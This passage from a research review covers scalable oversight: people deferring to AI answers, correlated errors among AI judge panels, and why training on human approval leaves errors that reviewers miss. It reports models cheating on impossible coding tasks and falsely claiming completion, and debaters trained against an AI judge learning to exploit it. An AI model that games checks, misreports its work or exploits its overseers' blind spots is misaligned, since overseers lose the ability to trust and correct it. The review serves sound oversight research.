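In many real uses, the judge already knows what the AI system thinks, and knows that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how this knowledge affects her verdict. They first reanalysed a well-known positive result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone.

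On a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This is plausible but unproven, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, conversation length made no significant difference.

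Deferring to a model on questions a person can't answer can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. She scores 55% alone and the model scores 70%. If she answers what she knows and defers on the rest, the pair scores 82% (own calculation). But she hasn't caught any errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Once the model is right about everything she knows, the pair does no better than the model alone.

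Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which is significantly worse. Another group also read a short argument for each option and scored 73%, which is not significantly different from the model's score.

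The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

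The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but they still accepted too many wrong answers.

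Participants' explanations suggest that several erred because they found nothing that contradicted the AI system and took this as a sign that it was right. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

These experiments used older models and did not include a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say that the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But the results do raise the standard for a protocol, which should help human judges beat those who simply consult a frontier model that chose its own answer. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a protocol met that standard. Most debate experiments use an easier comparison, in which a consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, so trusting it is a bad strategy.

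A judge who defers to the AI system gets the same questions wrong as the system does. This overlap is worrying for the theory, and estimating her error rate from questions she answers unaided would not reveal it.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

*SLMJury* (2026) directly tests whether small language models err independently when they judge whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels 89.61%. Three judges as good as the best one would have reached about 97% if their errors had been independent (own calculation). The models did no better when they discussed the answer together.

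The reason is that the best judges mostly fail on the same questions. If K judges each err with probability e, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{K}\big[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\big].$$

When the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ̄, is zero, the variance of the panel's average error shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. When the correlation is 0.5, the variance never falls below half its value for a single judge, and averaging a hundred judges reduces it only about as much as averaging two independent ones (own calculation).

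Different kinds of judge may share fewer errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares panels of seven AI judges that discussed a debate after reading it. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five different models. The researchers instructed four members of each panel to start with one belief about the topic and three to start with the opposite belief. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the single-model panels' accuracy, to 48.1%.

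In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of models caused the difference.

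The evidence for people is less clear. After the debate, majority votes among human judges were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Individual participants were right 61.3% of the time. If three judges with that accuracy erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 67% of the time. With only about 72 groups, the data are compatible with either independent or strongly correlated errors (own calculation).

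### Why training may leave the errors that reviewers miss

Shared errors become more dangerous when an AI system learns from the reviewers who make them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could undermine plans to have AI agents do safety research, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. They are concerned about research that requires judgments people systematically get wrong. An agent that learns from human approval will stop making the mistakes reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will be ones they miss.

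In a hypothetical set of reports with 100 errors, reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each of 90 errors and a 10% chance of catching each of the other ten, so they catch 82 on average. If each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, about seven errors remain after three rounds, and reviewers catch only 11% of those. The reports are far better, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that a report contains no serious error.

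Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI errors may be hard to spot. Agents may make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might write a test for hidden misbehaviour and give it a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents may also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, or use arguments that people can't follow.

They also expect AI outputs to have correlated errors because copies of an agent share weights, training data and a training process. They imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about once in ten million cases. But if all ten depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every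 paper misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10% (own calculation). The overall conclusion would then be overconfident even if every paper were sound given its assumptions.

This affects the debate protocols that reward arguments with many separate pieces of evidence, because these protocols need the evidence to be independent. Bowkis and colleagues say existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to handle correlated uncertainty when they combine the answers to sub-questions.

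Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and the size of the effect is unknown. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These tests show that models will produce work that only looks successful, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and that human research contains errors too. They fear that, although later experiments expose errors in most sciences, the first sign of a mistake in safety research could be the release of a dangerous system.

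### How would anyone measure a judge's error rate?

To count a judge's errors, researchers need to know the right answers, and often the right reasons, because a judge may reject a flawed solution over an imaginary mistake and miss the real one. If researchers record only her verdict, this counts as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. One part of the collection consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it.

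The expert notes could also help explain why judges do worse on harder questions. Judges may find the debates confusing without rewarding dishonesty, or false arguments may start to work as well as true ones. Both would lower accuracy, but the second would also teach debaters to lie. Researchers can use the notes to check whether the winning side pointed to a real flaw.

This kind of data is expensive to collect and imperfect. Experts considered only 120 of the 192 Lojban solutions unambiguous enough to use. Recchia and colleagues used another language model to decide whether a judge had found the same error as the expert, and that model can also make mistakes.

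The judge's own confidence is an easier signal to collect. In the human debate and discussion experiments, judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. A developer could therefore gain some accuracy by setting aside the less confident judgments, but only about 28% would remain. A quarter of those would still be wrong, and a skilled debater would try to produce such confident errors.

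Experiments also tend to contain far more false claims than a working system would. A human judge who sees a false claim in every debate knows to look for one. UK AISI warns that auditors of AI systems may instead see output that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. Judges could therefore have a much lower error rate in an experiment than at work.

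A more basic limitation is that most of these experiments use debaters that were never trained against the judge. The models argued for assigned answers or followed instructions about style. The measured error rates therefore come from ordinary debates, but Irving's assumption may have to hold for the questions debaters choose after learning the judge's weaknesses.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is an exception, since its debaters did train against an AI judge. To guard against weaknesses they could foresee, the researchers instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because a debater might invent the result. Wells and colleagues also trained debaters against a weaker AI judge in 2026. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy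 in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment in which debaters train at length against human judges. Small studies can't replace one because they can easily miss errors on rare topics. If people reliably misjudge a topic that makes up 1% of questions, an experiment with 92 judgments has a 60% chance of including that topic, and if it does, will most likely include it only once. A debater that trains on 100,000 verdicts would encounter the topic about a thousand times (own calculation).
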